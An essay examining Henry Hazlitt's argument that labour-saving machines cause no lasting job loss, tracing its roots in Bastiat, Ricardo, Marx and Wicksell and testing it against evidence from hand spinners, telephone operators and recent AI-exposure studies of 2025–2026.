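# Hazlitt's "Curse of Machinery" and the Debate over AI and Jobs

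## Hazlitt's chapter and the tradition behind it

Technological unemployment is unemployment caused by new machines or methods that need less labour. People have feared it since the first factories, and many now expect it from artificial intelligence. One of the most popular replies comes from the American journalist Henry Hazlitt. In a short chapter of *Economics in One Lesson* called "The Curse of Machinery", Hazlitt (1946) argued that labour-saving machines cause no lasting net loss of jobs. He reasoned that whoever saves money by using a machine spends it on something else, and that this spending creates work elsewhere for the people the machine displaced. Economists call this compensation.

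People arguing about machines and work tend to conflate three questions: whether there are jobs for those who want them, what those jobs pay, and how long someone who loses a job takes to find another. Hazlitt addressed all three, but he argued much more forcefully about the first.

### One lesson and four parts

Hazlitt described himself as a "working newspaper man" and claimed no originality. His one lesson is to judge any policy or development by its effects over time and on every group, including the groups nobody is looking at. He thought most bad economics comes from considering only the short-term effects or only one group. He admitted that the classical economists, the school that followed Adam Smith, had made the opposite mistake, focusing so much on the long run and the whole community that they grew callous about the people progress hurt. But he thought hardly anyone still made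 that mistake in 1946, apart from a few professional economists.

The machinery chapter begins with a history of alarms about machines, which Hazlitt tells mostly for laughs. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith wrote that a man without machinery could hardly make one pin a day, let alone twenty, but that with it he could make 4,800. If machines simply throw people out of work, Hazlitt reckoned, pin-making already had 99.98 per cent unemployment. The joke works even though he used the slowest pin-maker to get that figure and Smith gave much of the credit to dividing the work among specialists. Hazlitt then covers the riots against stocking frames and cotton-spinning machines, in trades that later employed far more people than before, and the Technocrats, a group who blamed machines for the unemployment of 1932. He ends with the trade unions of his own day, citing plumbers in Houston who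 would install ready-threaded pipe only if someone first cut the thread off one end and made a new one on the site.

In the middle of the mockery, Hazlitt concedes that the English stocking knitters who smashed the new frames were acting rationally, so far as they were thinking of their own futures. Most of them and their families took forty years to escape the misery that followed. Their mistake, he says, was to believe that the machine had permanently shrunk the trade. Hazlitt doesn't specify the length of his "long run", which for these knitters was longer than a career, but he allows in his opening chapter that some consequences take decades to appear.

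In the second part, Hazlitt makes his main argument using the example of an overcoat maker who installs a machine and dismisses half the workforce. He concludes that, on balance, machines "do not throw men out of work".

Hazlitt also criticizes fellow defenders of machinery who praise it for creating jobs. Any poor country, he argues, can keep everyone busy with "long, weary, back-breaking employment". He thinks machines are good because they raise production, and the gain reaches workers through lower prices, higher money wages, or both. Either way, he says, machines raise real wages, meaning what wages will buy. Where everybody already has a job, a new machine cannot add more jobs. It may even increase voluntary unemployment, since people can afford shorter hours and the young and the old no longer need to work. Three chapters later he denies that we must choose between high production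 with part of the population living on open relief and full employment through make-work, but says the first would be better.

Hazlitt ends with the case of Joe Smith, who has lost his job to a machine. Writers who look only at Joe forget Tom Jones, who has just found work making the machine, and Daisy Miller, who can now buy a coat at half the price. But Hazlitt insists that economists must also remember Joe, who may have spent years on a skill that no longer has a market and whose pay drops overnight from a skilled man's wage to an unskilled man's. Hazlitt lists separation pay, unemployment compensation, relief, and training at public expense as possible ways to help him, but does not choose among them because he says the question would take him beyond his point.

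Hazlitt is therefore making three claims. He argues step by step for the first, that machines cause no lasting net loss of jobs. He gives the second, that real wages rise, a paragraph and the words "in any case". He gives the third, that any extra idleness is voluntary, little more than a parenthesis. The first could be true even if the second is false, since everyone might find work but at worse pay. The third depends on the second, because people can choose shorter hours only when the hours they do work pay enough to live on. Joe Smith's idleness is not voluntary, so the third claim can apply only after people like him have recovered from losing their jobs, and it leaves open how long that takes.

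### Bastiat's two francs

Hazlitt said his greatest debt was to Frédéric Bastiat (1801–1850), a French economist and member of the National Assembly who wrote witty pamphlets for free trade. Bastiat published *What is Seen and What is Not Seen* in July 1850, about six months before he died. It was his third attempt, because he had lost the first manuscript while moving house and burned the second for being too serious. The first edition was subtitled "Political Economy in One Lesson", and the editors of the modern Liberty Fund edition think Hazlitt probably took his title from it.

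Hazlitt took much more than the title from Bastiat. The eighth section of *What Is Seen and What Is Not Seen* opens with the popular cry "A curse on machines!" and answers it with a story about James Goodfellow, the French everyman. Goodfellow pays two workers a franc each. He then rigs up ropes and weights that halve the work, so he keeps one man, dismisses the other and has a franc left over. Everyone sees the dismissed man, but nobody sees the spare franc. When Goodfellow spends it, it employs an idle worker to make something that nobody could have had before. The country gets the old product and a new one from the same amount of labour. Later, competition forces Goodfellow to cut his price by a franc. The saving then goes to his customers, who spend it instead.

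Bastiat raises one awkward objection on his opponents' behalf. Goodfellow might keep both men, who would bid against each other until each worked for ten sous, or half a franc. No job would disappear, but pay would halve. Bastiat answers that the freed franc adds as much to the demand for labour as the dismissed man adds to the supply, so there is no reason for wages to fall. This holds if somebody spends the franc and all of it goes to a worker. Bastiat addresses the first condition in a parenthesis, where he says that savings always get spent, and builds the second into the story. The labour share, which is the part of spending or income that workers receive as wages, is 100 per cent in the story of the two francs.

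Bastiat also rejected an easier defence of machines. Other writers had argued that a machine makes a product cheaper, so people buy more of it and the trade ends up employing as many workers as before. This can happen when demand is elastic, meaning that buyers spend more in total on the product after its price falls. Bastiat called the argument "not scientific", because anyone who relies on it has to concede that machines do harm wherever people want no more of the product. If all the men in a country wear hats and a machine halves the price, they may not buy a single extra hat, but they will spend the money they save on something else, such as food or furniture, and it will pay wages there. Bastiat had seen newspaper subscriptions fall from 80 francs to 48, which left each subscriber 32 francs to spend on whatever he liked. Hazlitt makes the same point with overcoats, using a case in which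 shops sell no more of them after the price falls.

Hazlitt and Bastiat differ most in how they treat the displaced worker. Bastiat mentions the workers' temporary suffering only in an objection he attributes to someone else, and then says that a short essay cannot answer every objection. Hazlitt adds Joe Smith, who has no real counterpart in Bastiat, and this makes Hazlitt's version more candid.

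### The lump of labour

In his next chapter, Hazlitt argues that schemes to spread work around rest on the mistaken belief that there is only "a fixed amount of work to ...", an error he sees as close to the fear of machines. Economists call this the lump-of-labour fallacy. If the amount of work were fixed, any work a machine did would be lost to people. Hazlitt replies that there is no limit to the amount of work as long as any human wish that work could fill remains unsatisfied.

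The name is older than Hazlitt's book. David F. Schloss, a British investigator of wages, coined "the theory of the Lump of Labour" in an 1891 article on why working men disliked piece-work, which is pay by the amount produced. He reprinted the article in *Methods of Industrial Remuneration*, where he tells of a dockyard worker who made washers on a boring machine. The man had roughly doubled his output since going on to piece-work, and he felt guilty about it: "I am taking away the work of another man." Schloss found the same thought in union documents. A labourers' lodge in Bradford warned its members that doing double the required work left others unemployed all year. But Schloss also said that workers had reasons for going slow that didn't depend on any belief about the total amount of work. Some rules protected men from exhaustion, and some protected them from employers who cut the piece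 rate as soon as anyone worked faster.

Schloss expressly set aside the length of the working day and thought an eight-hour day highly desirable. Later economists nevertheless used his phrase mainly against proposals to share out work by shortening hours. Tom Walker, in *The "Lump-of-Labor" Case Against Work-Sharing*, objects that they attribute a belief in a fixed amount of work to people who never held it. One of his examples is a 1996 paper on working hours in Germany by the economist Jennifer Hunt, which opens by tracing popular support for work-sharing to this belief. Hunt qualifies the claim with "usually" and "sometimes", but Walker wants evidence for it. He also looked the fallacy up in three dictionaries of economics. Their editors agreed on the definition but gave three different explanations of why the belief was wrong, and they cited no authority for any of it.

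Walker also points out that supporters of shorter hours have a good argument that does not assume a fixed amount of work. The British economist Sydney Chapman set it out in 1909. Tired people produce less per hour, so a shorter day can lower the cost of each unit, and cheaper goods sell in greater numbers. Walker says that over the long run, shorter hours create jobs in the same way a mechanical loom does. This reasoning is close to Hazlitt's, though Hazlitt opposed the policy.

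In *Why economists dislike a lump of labor* (2007), Walker called the usual explanations of the fallacy inconsistent and contradictory. In EconoSpeak's *as common as ditchwater* (2016), he called the theory "strictly Schloss's fiction", a caricature of workers drawn for their social superiors. That last claim seems too strong, because unless Schloss invented his quotations, the washer-maker and the Bradford lodge did think something of the kind. Walker himself has found an educated man who defended a version of it. Angry Bear's *‘A Certain Quantity of Labour to be Performed’* gives his account of Thomas Chalmers, a Scottish church leader who wrote in 1808 that there is "a certain quantity of work to be done". But Chalmers went on to make a more modest claim than the fallacy, that the quantity does not grow much just because workers offer to do it for less. This claim about how employers respond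 to lower wages may be false, but that is a question for evidence and involves no logical error.

The fallacy is a real error that some people have made, but each accusation still needs proof, including accusations against people who worry about AI. A person can fear a particular machine because they believe it will remove jobs faster than new spending creates them, or that the new jobs will go to somebody else. Robert Hoxie, an American economist who studied trade unions, made this point in 1917, in a passage that Angry Bear's *Hoxie on “Fixed Group Demand Theory” (the “lump of labor”)* (2017) reprints. He granted that the economists were right about society as a whole in the long run, but wrote that for the workers "there is no society as a whole". A stocking knitter in Hazlitt's example depended on the demand for stocking knitters, and for the years that mattered to him, the work on offer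 was in effect fixed.

### How far the reductio reaches

All three defenders of machinery liked to take the other side's belief to an absurd conclusion. Bastiat said that if machines bring poverty, the people of industrial Lancaster ought to be fleeing to Ireland, which had no machines, to find work. Schloss imagined farmers giving up steam ploughs for iron ones, then iron for wood, until they were scratching the ground with their fingers. Hazlitt applied the argument to all of history. He said that if machines cause ever-growing unemployment, then all past technical progress was a calamity, beginning when primitive man first tried to save himself effort. He also asked why freight should go from New York to Chicago by rail when so many more men could carry it on their backs.

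This is a reductio ad absurdum, which assumes an opponent's claim, derives something nobody can accept, and so rejects the claim. It refutes the claim that every machine destroys jobs on balance, because most adults still had jobs after ploughs, looms and railways arrived. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that some machines could destroy jobs on balance under some conditions. Someone who holds the weaker view can accept the railway example, point out that the porters displaced by the railway could do many things a locomotive could not, and ask whether the same will be true of workers displaced by a machine with a much wider range of abilities. The extreme case is full substitution, in which AI and robots can do nearly all the work that people now do for pay, as well as any newly created jobs. No machine in Hazlitt's chapter could do anything close to that range of work.

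Eleanor Roosevelt, one of Hazlitt's targets, held a conditional view of this kind. He quotes a 1945 newspaper column in which she wrote that "we have reached a point today" where labour-saving devices are good only if they do not put the worker out of a job. She may have been wrong, but her claim was about conditions in 1945, and the absurdity of carrying freight by hand does not show whether those conditions had changed.

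The claim that machines eliminate jobs implies that progress was a calamity only if progress is measured in jobs, and Hazlitt refuses to measure it that way a few pages later. By his own standard, production, someone could believe that machines reduce the amount of paid work and still be very glad of them. He would presumably answer that he is using his opponents' measure. That is fair, but then the reductio works only against opponents who do measure progress in jobs.

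Hazlitt seems to have known that historical examples could not prove his case alone. He expected critics to object that things were different now, and he responded with a principle rather than more examples. History and statistics, he wrote, are "useless in economics unless accompanied by a basic deductive understanding of the facts". One has to know why the earlier machines left people in work. This is a good rule, and it applies to Hazlitt as much as to his critics. To argue from the growth of the cotton trade that the next machine will turn out the same way, one has to show that the reasons for that growth still apply. People must spend what the machine saves them. Enough of that spending must reach other people as wages. And the displaced workers must be able to do the new work, at a wage worth having, better or more cheaply than another machine could.

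## How money saved by a machine pays for other work

Hazlitt defends his conclusion about jobs by tracing the money that the overcoat maker used to pay the half of his workforce he dismissed.

### Where the coat makers' wages go

Some of the money goes to the people who build the machine. Hazlitt admits that this work cannot replace all the jobs lost, because nobody would buy a machine that cost as much in wages as it saved. But workers build the machine first, and the savings may take years, so employment can rise at the start.

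Once the machine has paid for itself, the manufacturer makes extra profit, since he still charges the old price. He can buy more machines to make more coats, invest in another industry, or spend the money on personal purchases, such as a house or jewellery and furs for his wife. Whichever he does, Hazlitt says, he now pays out in indirect wages every dollar he saved in direct wages, "unless he is a pointless hoarder".

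His competitors then have to buy the machine too or lose business to him, and the price of a coat falls from $50 to $30, which passes the saving on to customers. If demand is elastic, they buy so many more coats that the trade may employ more people than before. If they buy no extra coats, each has $20 left over and spends it on something else, which creates jobs in other trades.

### Ten dismissals

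Hazlitt gives prices but no payroll, so his example doesn't show whether the new jobs match the old ones in number. Suppose, using invented figures, that the trade sells 1,000 coats a year at $50 each, and $40 of each price goes to wages. The total of $40,000 pays 20 workers $2,000 each. The machine halves the labour, so each coat now requires $20 in wages and, leaving out the cost of the machine, sells for $30. If sales stay at 1,000 coats, ten workers lose their jobs and customers have $20,000 more to spend on other things.

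If total spending and wage rates stay the same, the number of new jobs depends on the labour share of what customers buy instead, including the wages that suppliers pay. If that share is 80 per cent, as it was for the coats before the machine, $16,000 of the $20,000 goes to workers and pays for eight jobs. If it is 10 per cent, $2,000 goes to workers and pays for one job. All ten people find work only if the share is 100 per cent, as in Bastiat's story of the two francs.

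This is awkward for Hazlitt, because the $20,000 that the machine saved was all wages, while wages make up only part of the price of almost everything people buy. In the 80 per cent case, the other $4,000 goes to landlords and shareholders. Hazlitt might reply that they spend it too, but wage earners as a group have $4,000 less to spend, so total spending stays the same. For all 20 workers to earn $2,000 again, total spending would have to grow by about 11 per cent, assuming wages kept the same share of it.

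Elastic demand may not save the coat makers' jobs either. Each worker now makes 100 coats a year instead of 50, so the trade has to sell 2,000 coats to keep all 20 workers. If it sold 1,700, customers would spend $51,000, more than the original $50,000. Demand would be elastic by Hazlitt's definition, yet three of the 20 would still be out of work. Hazlitt was right to say only that more people "may" find jobs in the trade.

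All these sums depend on the customers spending their $20,000. Saving it does no harm if a borrower spends it instead, but in a slump there may not be enough willing borrowers. The displaced coat makers don't have to do the new work themselves, as long as they can take the jobs of people who leave to do it.

Wages may also have to adjust. In the 80 per cent case, the total wage bill falls from $40,000 to $36,000, which could keep all twenty people employed at $1,800 each. Whether they would be poorer depends on prices. A worker who buys one coat a year saves $20 on it, so his other purchases would have to cost $180 less in total to make up the rest of his $200 pay cut.

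### Ricardo changes his mind

David Ricardo, the leading English economist of the early nineteenth century, believed in compensation for most of his career. He reasoned that if machines quadrupled the output of stockings and demand only doubled, some stocking makers would lose their jobs, but the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would use it to employ people in other work. He retracted this view in 1821, when he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. The chapter gives an example in which compensation fails.

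A capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and other necessaries to support his workers. In an ordinary year, the workers produce £15,000 worth of necessaries. He consumes £2,000 worth, a profit of 10 per cent on his capital, and keeps £13,000 worth for the next year's wages.

In Ricardo's example, an employer has half his men spend a year building a machine. He pays £13,000 in wages as usual, but at the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessaries. After he takes his £2,000 profit, £5,500 is left for wages, so he can employ only about 42 per cent of the people he employed before. From then on, the machine and the smaller workforce produce £7,500 a year, just enough to replace the £5,500 and give him the same £2,000. He is no worse off and has no reason to go back, although the output of necessaries has halved. Ricardo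 concluded that when workers think machinery often harms them, their opinion "is not founded on prejudice and error".

Hazlitt's argument doesn't apply to Ricardo's example, because the machine leaves nobody with extra money to spend. Hazlitt also counts building the machine as a source of jobs, but in Ricardo's example building it causes the harm, because the men who build it aren't producing the food that next year's workers will live on. Nassau Senior explained this more clearly than Ricardo had in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), using a version of the example with 26 workers. He showed that the harm came from the cost of building the machine. There would be no harm if the capitalist gave up some of his own luxuries for two years and put the men who made them to work on the machine, or if the machine produced much more than Ricardo supposed.

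Senior knew of no recorded case in which an inanimate machine had reduced a country's yearly output. He was more worried about horses, another of Ricardo's examples, because they eat food that could support workers. In his example, five horses do the work of ten men and eat as much as eight. The farmer may gain by using them, but the farm then supports 18 men instead of 26. He thought this was happening in Ireland and causing much of the distress there.

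Ricardo did not want anyone to discourage machinery. He explained that he had imagined a sudden invention to make the principle clear. Real inventions, he said, come gradually and mostly use newly saved capital rather than capital that already pays wages. Cheaper goods would also let capitalists save more from the same income, and he expected these savings to soon create a larger fund for employing people than the one lost. Like Hazlitt, Ricardo therefore expected a recovery, but he also thought the demand for labour would grow more slowly than capital.

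Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, looked for assumptions that make the exact numbers in Ricardo's example work. In one version, the machine suits only land that is better than the worst land in use, and landlords receive the gain as higher rent. The effect on employment then depends on what the landlords buy. If they buy luxuries made by labour alone, an extra £8,250 of rent is enough to bring total employment back to its old level, but if making the luxuries also takes buildings and tools, employment may stay lower even with that extra rent. Ricardo himself argued that workers gain more when landlords keep servants than when they buy carriages.

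### McCulloch and Marx on compensation

Ricardo's change of mind appalled his follower J. R. McCulloch, a Scottish economist. *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (Ishii, 2018) reproduces parts of the letters they exchanged in June 1821. McCulloch complained that nothing could do more harm to political economy than a famous economist who defended one set of opinions one day and surrendered them the next. He also argued that employers install a machine only if it makes goods more cheaply, and he did not see how output could fall without prices rising. Ricardo replied that low prices are not much use to people who have lost their wages.

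In *The Principles of Political Economy*, McCulloch supposed that the price of cotton goods halves and people buy no more of them than before. A customer who used to pay two sovereigns (gold pound coins) now pays one and spends the "surplus sovereign" on something else. Hazlitt made the same argument much later, using a saving of $20.

The Swiss economist Sismondi had posed a harder case, in which a machine makes cotton goods only 5 per cent cheaper but replaces every cotton worker in England. The customers' saving would then employ only about one in twenty of those workers. McCulloch answered that Sismondi had forgotten the people who make the machines. If £20,000 spent on a machine does the work of £21,000 spent on wages, 20 out of every 21 workers can move to making machines, and the customers' saving will employ the last one. If each machine lasts ten years, there is less work in replacing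 machines, but the goods cost only about a seventh as much, so customers have far more to spend elsewhere. McCulloch accounts for all the money, but he treats it all as wages, even though machine makers also have to pay for iron and expect a profit.

Karl Marx made this objection in *Capital Volume One* (1867), using the example of a carpet manufacturer who employs 100 workers at £30 a year, then dismisses 50 and spends their £1,500 in wages on machinery. Marx says this frees no capital, because money that used to pay wages is now locked up in a machine. The machine's price covers materials and its maker's profit as well as the wages of the mechanics who build it. Those mechanics will stay in work only if one carpet manufacturer after another replaces workers with machines. If the machinery cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would employ at most 16 of the 50. The dismissed workers stop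 buying food and clothes, so the people who produce those may lose their jobs too, unless new demand comes from elsewhere.

This arithmetic leaves out the savings in later years. The manufacturer pays for the machine once but saves the wages every year. If the machine lasts ten years, it costs £150 a year, ignoring interest, and saves £1,500 a year. The remaining £1,350 goes to the manufacturer as profit or to his customers through cheaper carpets, and when they spend it, they can replace the demand lost when the workers were dismissed.

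Marx acknowledged something like this a few pages later, where he says that machine owners spend their growing wealth on luxuries and servants, and that machinery can increase employment in other industries. He refused to call this compensation, because new capital funded the jobs and they often went to people other than those who had lost work. A carpet maker who had spent years on one narrow task could expect only badly paid work in an overcrowded trade, while others took the new openings. The objection to Marx's arithmetic does not affect this part of his criticism, and Hazlitt's own Joe Smith is in much the same position as the carpet maker.

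### Wicksell's ten estates

In 1901 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell answered Ricardo with an argument that emphasised pay rather than jobs. He argued that competition sets the wage at labour's marginal product, the amount one more worker adds to output, so if workers lose their jobs, wages fall until it is profitable to hire them.

Wicksell imagined ten equal estates, each with 100 labourers who earn 500 shillings a year and produce 100,000 shillings' worth of goods. One landowner finds a method that needs only 50 men. It produces less, 77,500 shillings' worth, but his profit rises from 50,000 shillings to 52,500. If every landowner copied him, total output would fall, as Ricardo had feared. But the 50 dismissed men compete for work and drive wages down, which makes the older, more labour-intensive method competitive again. The other nine estates take on five men each, and the first takes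 back five. This happens at a wage of 450 shillings, where both methods earn the same profit and no other landowner has a reason to switch.

| All ten estates | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labourers employed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wage per labourer (shillings) | 500 | 450 |
| Total wages (shillings) | 500,000 | 450,000 |
| Landowners' income (shillings) | 500,000 | 551,500 |
| Total output (shillings) | 1,000,000 | 1,001,500 |

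Everyone has a job and output is slightly higher, so Wicksell is right on Ricardo's own question. But wages have fallen by 10 per cent, and since Wicksell holds prices constant, real wages have fallen just as much. The landowners gain 51,500 shillings, 1,500 from extra output and 50,000 from their workers. Wicksell thought that landowners' spending on luxuries might soften the fall in wages but could hardly reverse it. He also warned that a minimum wage could leave many of the dismissed men unemployed, and he preferred to let wages fall and supplement the workers' incomes in other ways. Humphrey (2004) summarizes the result in *Ricardo versus Wicksell on Job Losses and Technological Change* by saying that innovation benefits everyone if profit-sharing schemes supplement it.

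Ricardo had used much the same reasoning before he changed his mind. In a letter of March 1820 that Ishii quotes, he told McCulloch that if one man's steam engine made labour cheaper, other employers would no longer have a reason to buy engines. Ricardo concluded that wages would recover. But in Wicksell's example the fall in wages is permanent, because the lower wages keep everyone employed.

Wicksell thought that some inventions can lower wages, while others, such as one that makes useless land fertile, can raise them. A machine can increase the average output of workers while reducing what one more worker would add. Hazlitt misses this difference when he writes that machines raise wages "because they increase the productivity of the workers". In the coat factory, output per worker has doubled. But an employer deciding what to pay a coat maker cares how much output he would lose without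 that coat maker, and with the machine installed he might lose very little.

No argument in *Economics in One Lesson* rules this out. According to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, a recent paper on machinery and AI, automation can raise wages only if it comes with new tasks in which an extra worker is worth more, or with enough extra hiring in sectors that complement the machines. Even then, wages are unlikely to rise if workers can't bargain for a share of the gains. So even if Hazlitt is right about jobs, his claim about real wages needs separate evidence of what workers earned after the machines arrived.

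## What happened to workers whom machines displaced

Hazlitt's historical evidence covers the number of workers but not their earnings. His best example is cotton. He writes that when Richard Arkwright invented his spinning machinery in 1760, England had 7,900 cotton workers, of whom 5,200 spun on wheels and 2,700 wove. In 1787 a parliamentary inquiry found 320,000. Hazlitt calls this an increase of 4,400 per cent in the version of the chapter that FEE published in 1964. The correct figure is about 3,950 per cent, which still means the trade employed forty times as many people as before.

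Stocking knitting grew even more. By the end of the nineteenth century it employed at least a hundred men for every one at the start. Hazlitt took the knitters' forty years of misery from William Felkin's 1867 history of the industry. In the 1964 version he says Felkin's statement "seems implausible" but gives no reason. The misery and the growth are compatible, since hardly any of the original knitters can have lived to the end of the century. They may not have recovered even though Hazlitt shows that the trade did.

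### The hand spinners

Cotton was also a tiny part of British spinning. In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, a summary of his 2026 study, the economic historian Ben Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people in Britain spun cotton, wool or flax by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women, and they made up 8 per cent of the population. Hazlitt's 5,200 cotton spinners were less than 1 per cent of that total.

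Women could fit spinning around other work, and it could be the only paid work available in seasons when farms weren't hiring. Between 1760 and 1830, spinning machines, driven first by hand and later by water and steam, raised output per worker more than a hundredfold. They replaced hand spinning in cotton first and in wool and flax later, so Hazlitt's count probably ends before most hand spinners lost their work.

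Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources describing the work available to women in particular places. Around 1770 the agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half the places he had information about. In 1797 Frederick Eden, who surveyed the condition of the poor, found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. By 1834, when a royal commission on poor relief surveyed the parishes, work was much harder for women to find. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 34 per cent reported little or irregular work for women and 14 per cent reported none. Work was seasonal in 19 per cent, some of which also said it was scarce or irregular.

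Schneider then compared places that appear both in Young's books and in the 1834 survey. Around 1770 women could find work in all of these places, and more than 40 per cent of them had spinning. By the 1830s none reported any spinning, and half reported little or irregular work for women. The new factories could not make up the loss. In 1851 factory spinning employed less than 1 per cent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

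This method can't establish how many women were unemployed, as Schneider acknowledges, and some of the spinners surely found other jobs. It is also weak evidence of the cause, since a slump in farming would have left women short of work in 1834 too, although a number of parishes blamed the loss of spinning without being asked about it. But the parishes did report a lack of work for women some sixty years after the first machines. This counts against the suggestion by some scholars that women left paid work during the Industrial Revolution because they preferred housework or leisure, a view that would fit Hazlitt's claim that any extra idleness is voluntary.

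Compensation presumably created some jobs elsewhere, but they could be in a distant town or open only to men. Hazlitt's first claim could still be true, since it concerns the total number of jobs, but the spinners' daughters might have found no work to replace spinning.

Schneider calls spinning an atypical case because it employed so many people and the machines were so much more productive. The trade would have had to sell a hundred times as much yarn to keep every spinner in work after a hundredfold rise in output per worker, and few inventions raise output that much. Schneider and Vipond (2023) agree with Hazlitt in *The Past and Future of Work* that new jobs have outnumbered lost ones over the past two hundred years. They also argue that the size of a disruption probably affects how smoothly workers adapt to it, and that the first Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent for what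 technologists expect from AI.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years AT&T, the dominant telephone company, replaced them with dial telephones and mechanical switches in over half of its network, one city at a time. This gradual change let Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compare cities that had switched to dial with similar cities that had not, which is a much cleaner test than the hand spinners offer. They studied 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched by 1940.

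After a city adopted mechanical switching, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked there as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. Operators held only about 2 per cent of young women's jobs, but turnover was high, so as many as 10 to 15 per cent of some age groups may have lost the chance to start work as operators. Yet the young women who came of age afterwards were as likely to have jobs as those who came before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, and others went into lower-paid work such as serving food. Wage data for the period are limited, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's pay fell significantly.

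The women who were already operators did worse. Because many changed their surnames when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to follow them from one census to the next. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood. In cities that kept their switchboards, operators were 24 percentage points more likely than the other women to be working as operators ten years later. In cities that changed to dial, this gap was 8 points smaller. Among women aged 26 or over, who were more likely to have made a career of the job, the gap was about 40 points in cities that kept their switchboards and 12 points smaller in those that changed to dial. Operators in the dial cities were also less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

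A 1933 report by the US Women's Bureau covered 78 women who had lost their jobs as operators to dial telephones in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work in other industries, though many had spent time unemployed and then earned less. The other 27, more than a third, had done neither. Some of them may have married and stopped looking for work, but others were in the same position as Hazlitt's Joe Smith.

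Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that savings from the machine explain why later cohorts found work, because dial switching did little for productivity and so freed little money. They think employers instead found new uses for the young women who would otherwise have been operators, since most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Hazlitt's mechanism may also have operated, but a comparison between cities could easily miss it, because savings spent all over the country would have created jobs in cities with and without dial alike. Demand clearly mattered, since in cities where the Great Depression had weakened it, the lost jobs seem to have outweighed the new ones.

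### Job titles since 1940

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) counted the new kinds of work that have appeared across the American economy. Census Bureau staff classify the jobs people write on their forms using an index of about 30,000 job titles, and they add new titles as they find them. Autor and his co-authors compared editions of the index to date each addition, such as "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. They estimate that most Americans now work in specialities introduced after 1940. A 2022 version of the paper put the share at 60 per cent of employment in 2018.

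This is good evidence against the idea that the amount of work is fixed. It is weaker evidence that people keep inventing entirely new things to do, because a solar electrician is still an electrician, and people paid for manicures long before 2000. It also doesn't show whether the people who lost old jobs got the new ones. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, most of it has been in highly paid professions, with a smaller amount in low-paid services, so a clerk who loses a job today may have to choose between years of training and a pay cut.

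To find out where new work comes from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers in an occupation perform. An automatic mail-processing machine, for instance, matched the work of mail handlers. They counted a patent as augmentation, meaning that it makes the workers' output better or more varied, if it resembled what the occupation produces. A method of strengthening fingernails, for example, gave nail technicians something more to sell. Occupations with many augmentation patents gained new job titles and more jobs, while automation patents brought no new titles and reduced employment in the occupations they matched. The results held when the economists used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to separate cause from effect.

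So the new occupations came largely from other inventions and from growing demand in the same decades, not from the automation itself. Hazlitt's argument doesn't depend on new occupations, since customers can spend what they save on existing services such as restaurant meals as easily as on new products such as solar panels. But anyone who cites the 60 per cent figure to show that automation replaces the jobs it takes assumes that augmentation will keep pace. Autor and his co-authors found signs that since 1980 automation has reduced the demand for labour more strongly than before, while augmentation has not raised it more strongly. They warn that their measures are too rough to settle the matter.

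### Slow hiring and few layoffs

If AI were displacing workers on the scale that machines displaced hand spinners, American unemployment would be soaring. It was 4.2 per cent in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026). *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that employers laid off only 1 per cent of their workers in September, and that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was the lowest on record in early November. Economists at the bank Goldman Sachs noted that layoffs had stayed historically low, though the year had begun with fears of mass layoffs.

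Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland in November, examined occupations exposed to AI, meaning that AI can do many of their tasks. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in these occupations than in others, especially among the young. Workers in them are not losing their jobs any faster, but they are taking longer to find new ones.

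Slower hiring can raise unemployment even if layoffs don't increase. Suppose that each month ten people in a town lose their jobs and a quarter of the unemployed find work. Unemployment settles at 40 people, because a quarter of 40 is ten. If only a fifth find work each month, it settles at 50. Some of the harm may not show up in layoffs or benefit claims, such as when a graduate never gets a first job.

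*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report on the missing hires by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers calculate that the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. That is a big assumption, and they say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

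### Young workers and everyone else

The clearest losses are among the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes affecting whole firms. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady. Customer service and software development both show this pattern.

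Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same trouble in unemployment rates and did not find it. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when new graduates look for work and their unemployment is highest. The rate had not jumped compared with the previous four summers, and it had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't searching for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase in 2026.

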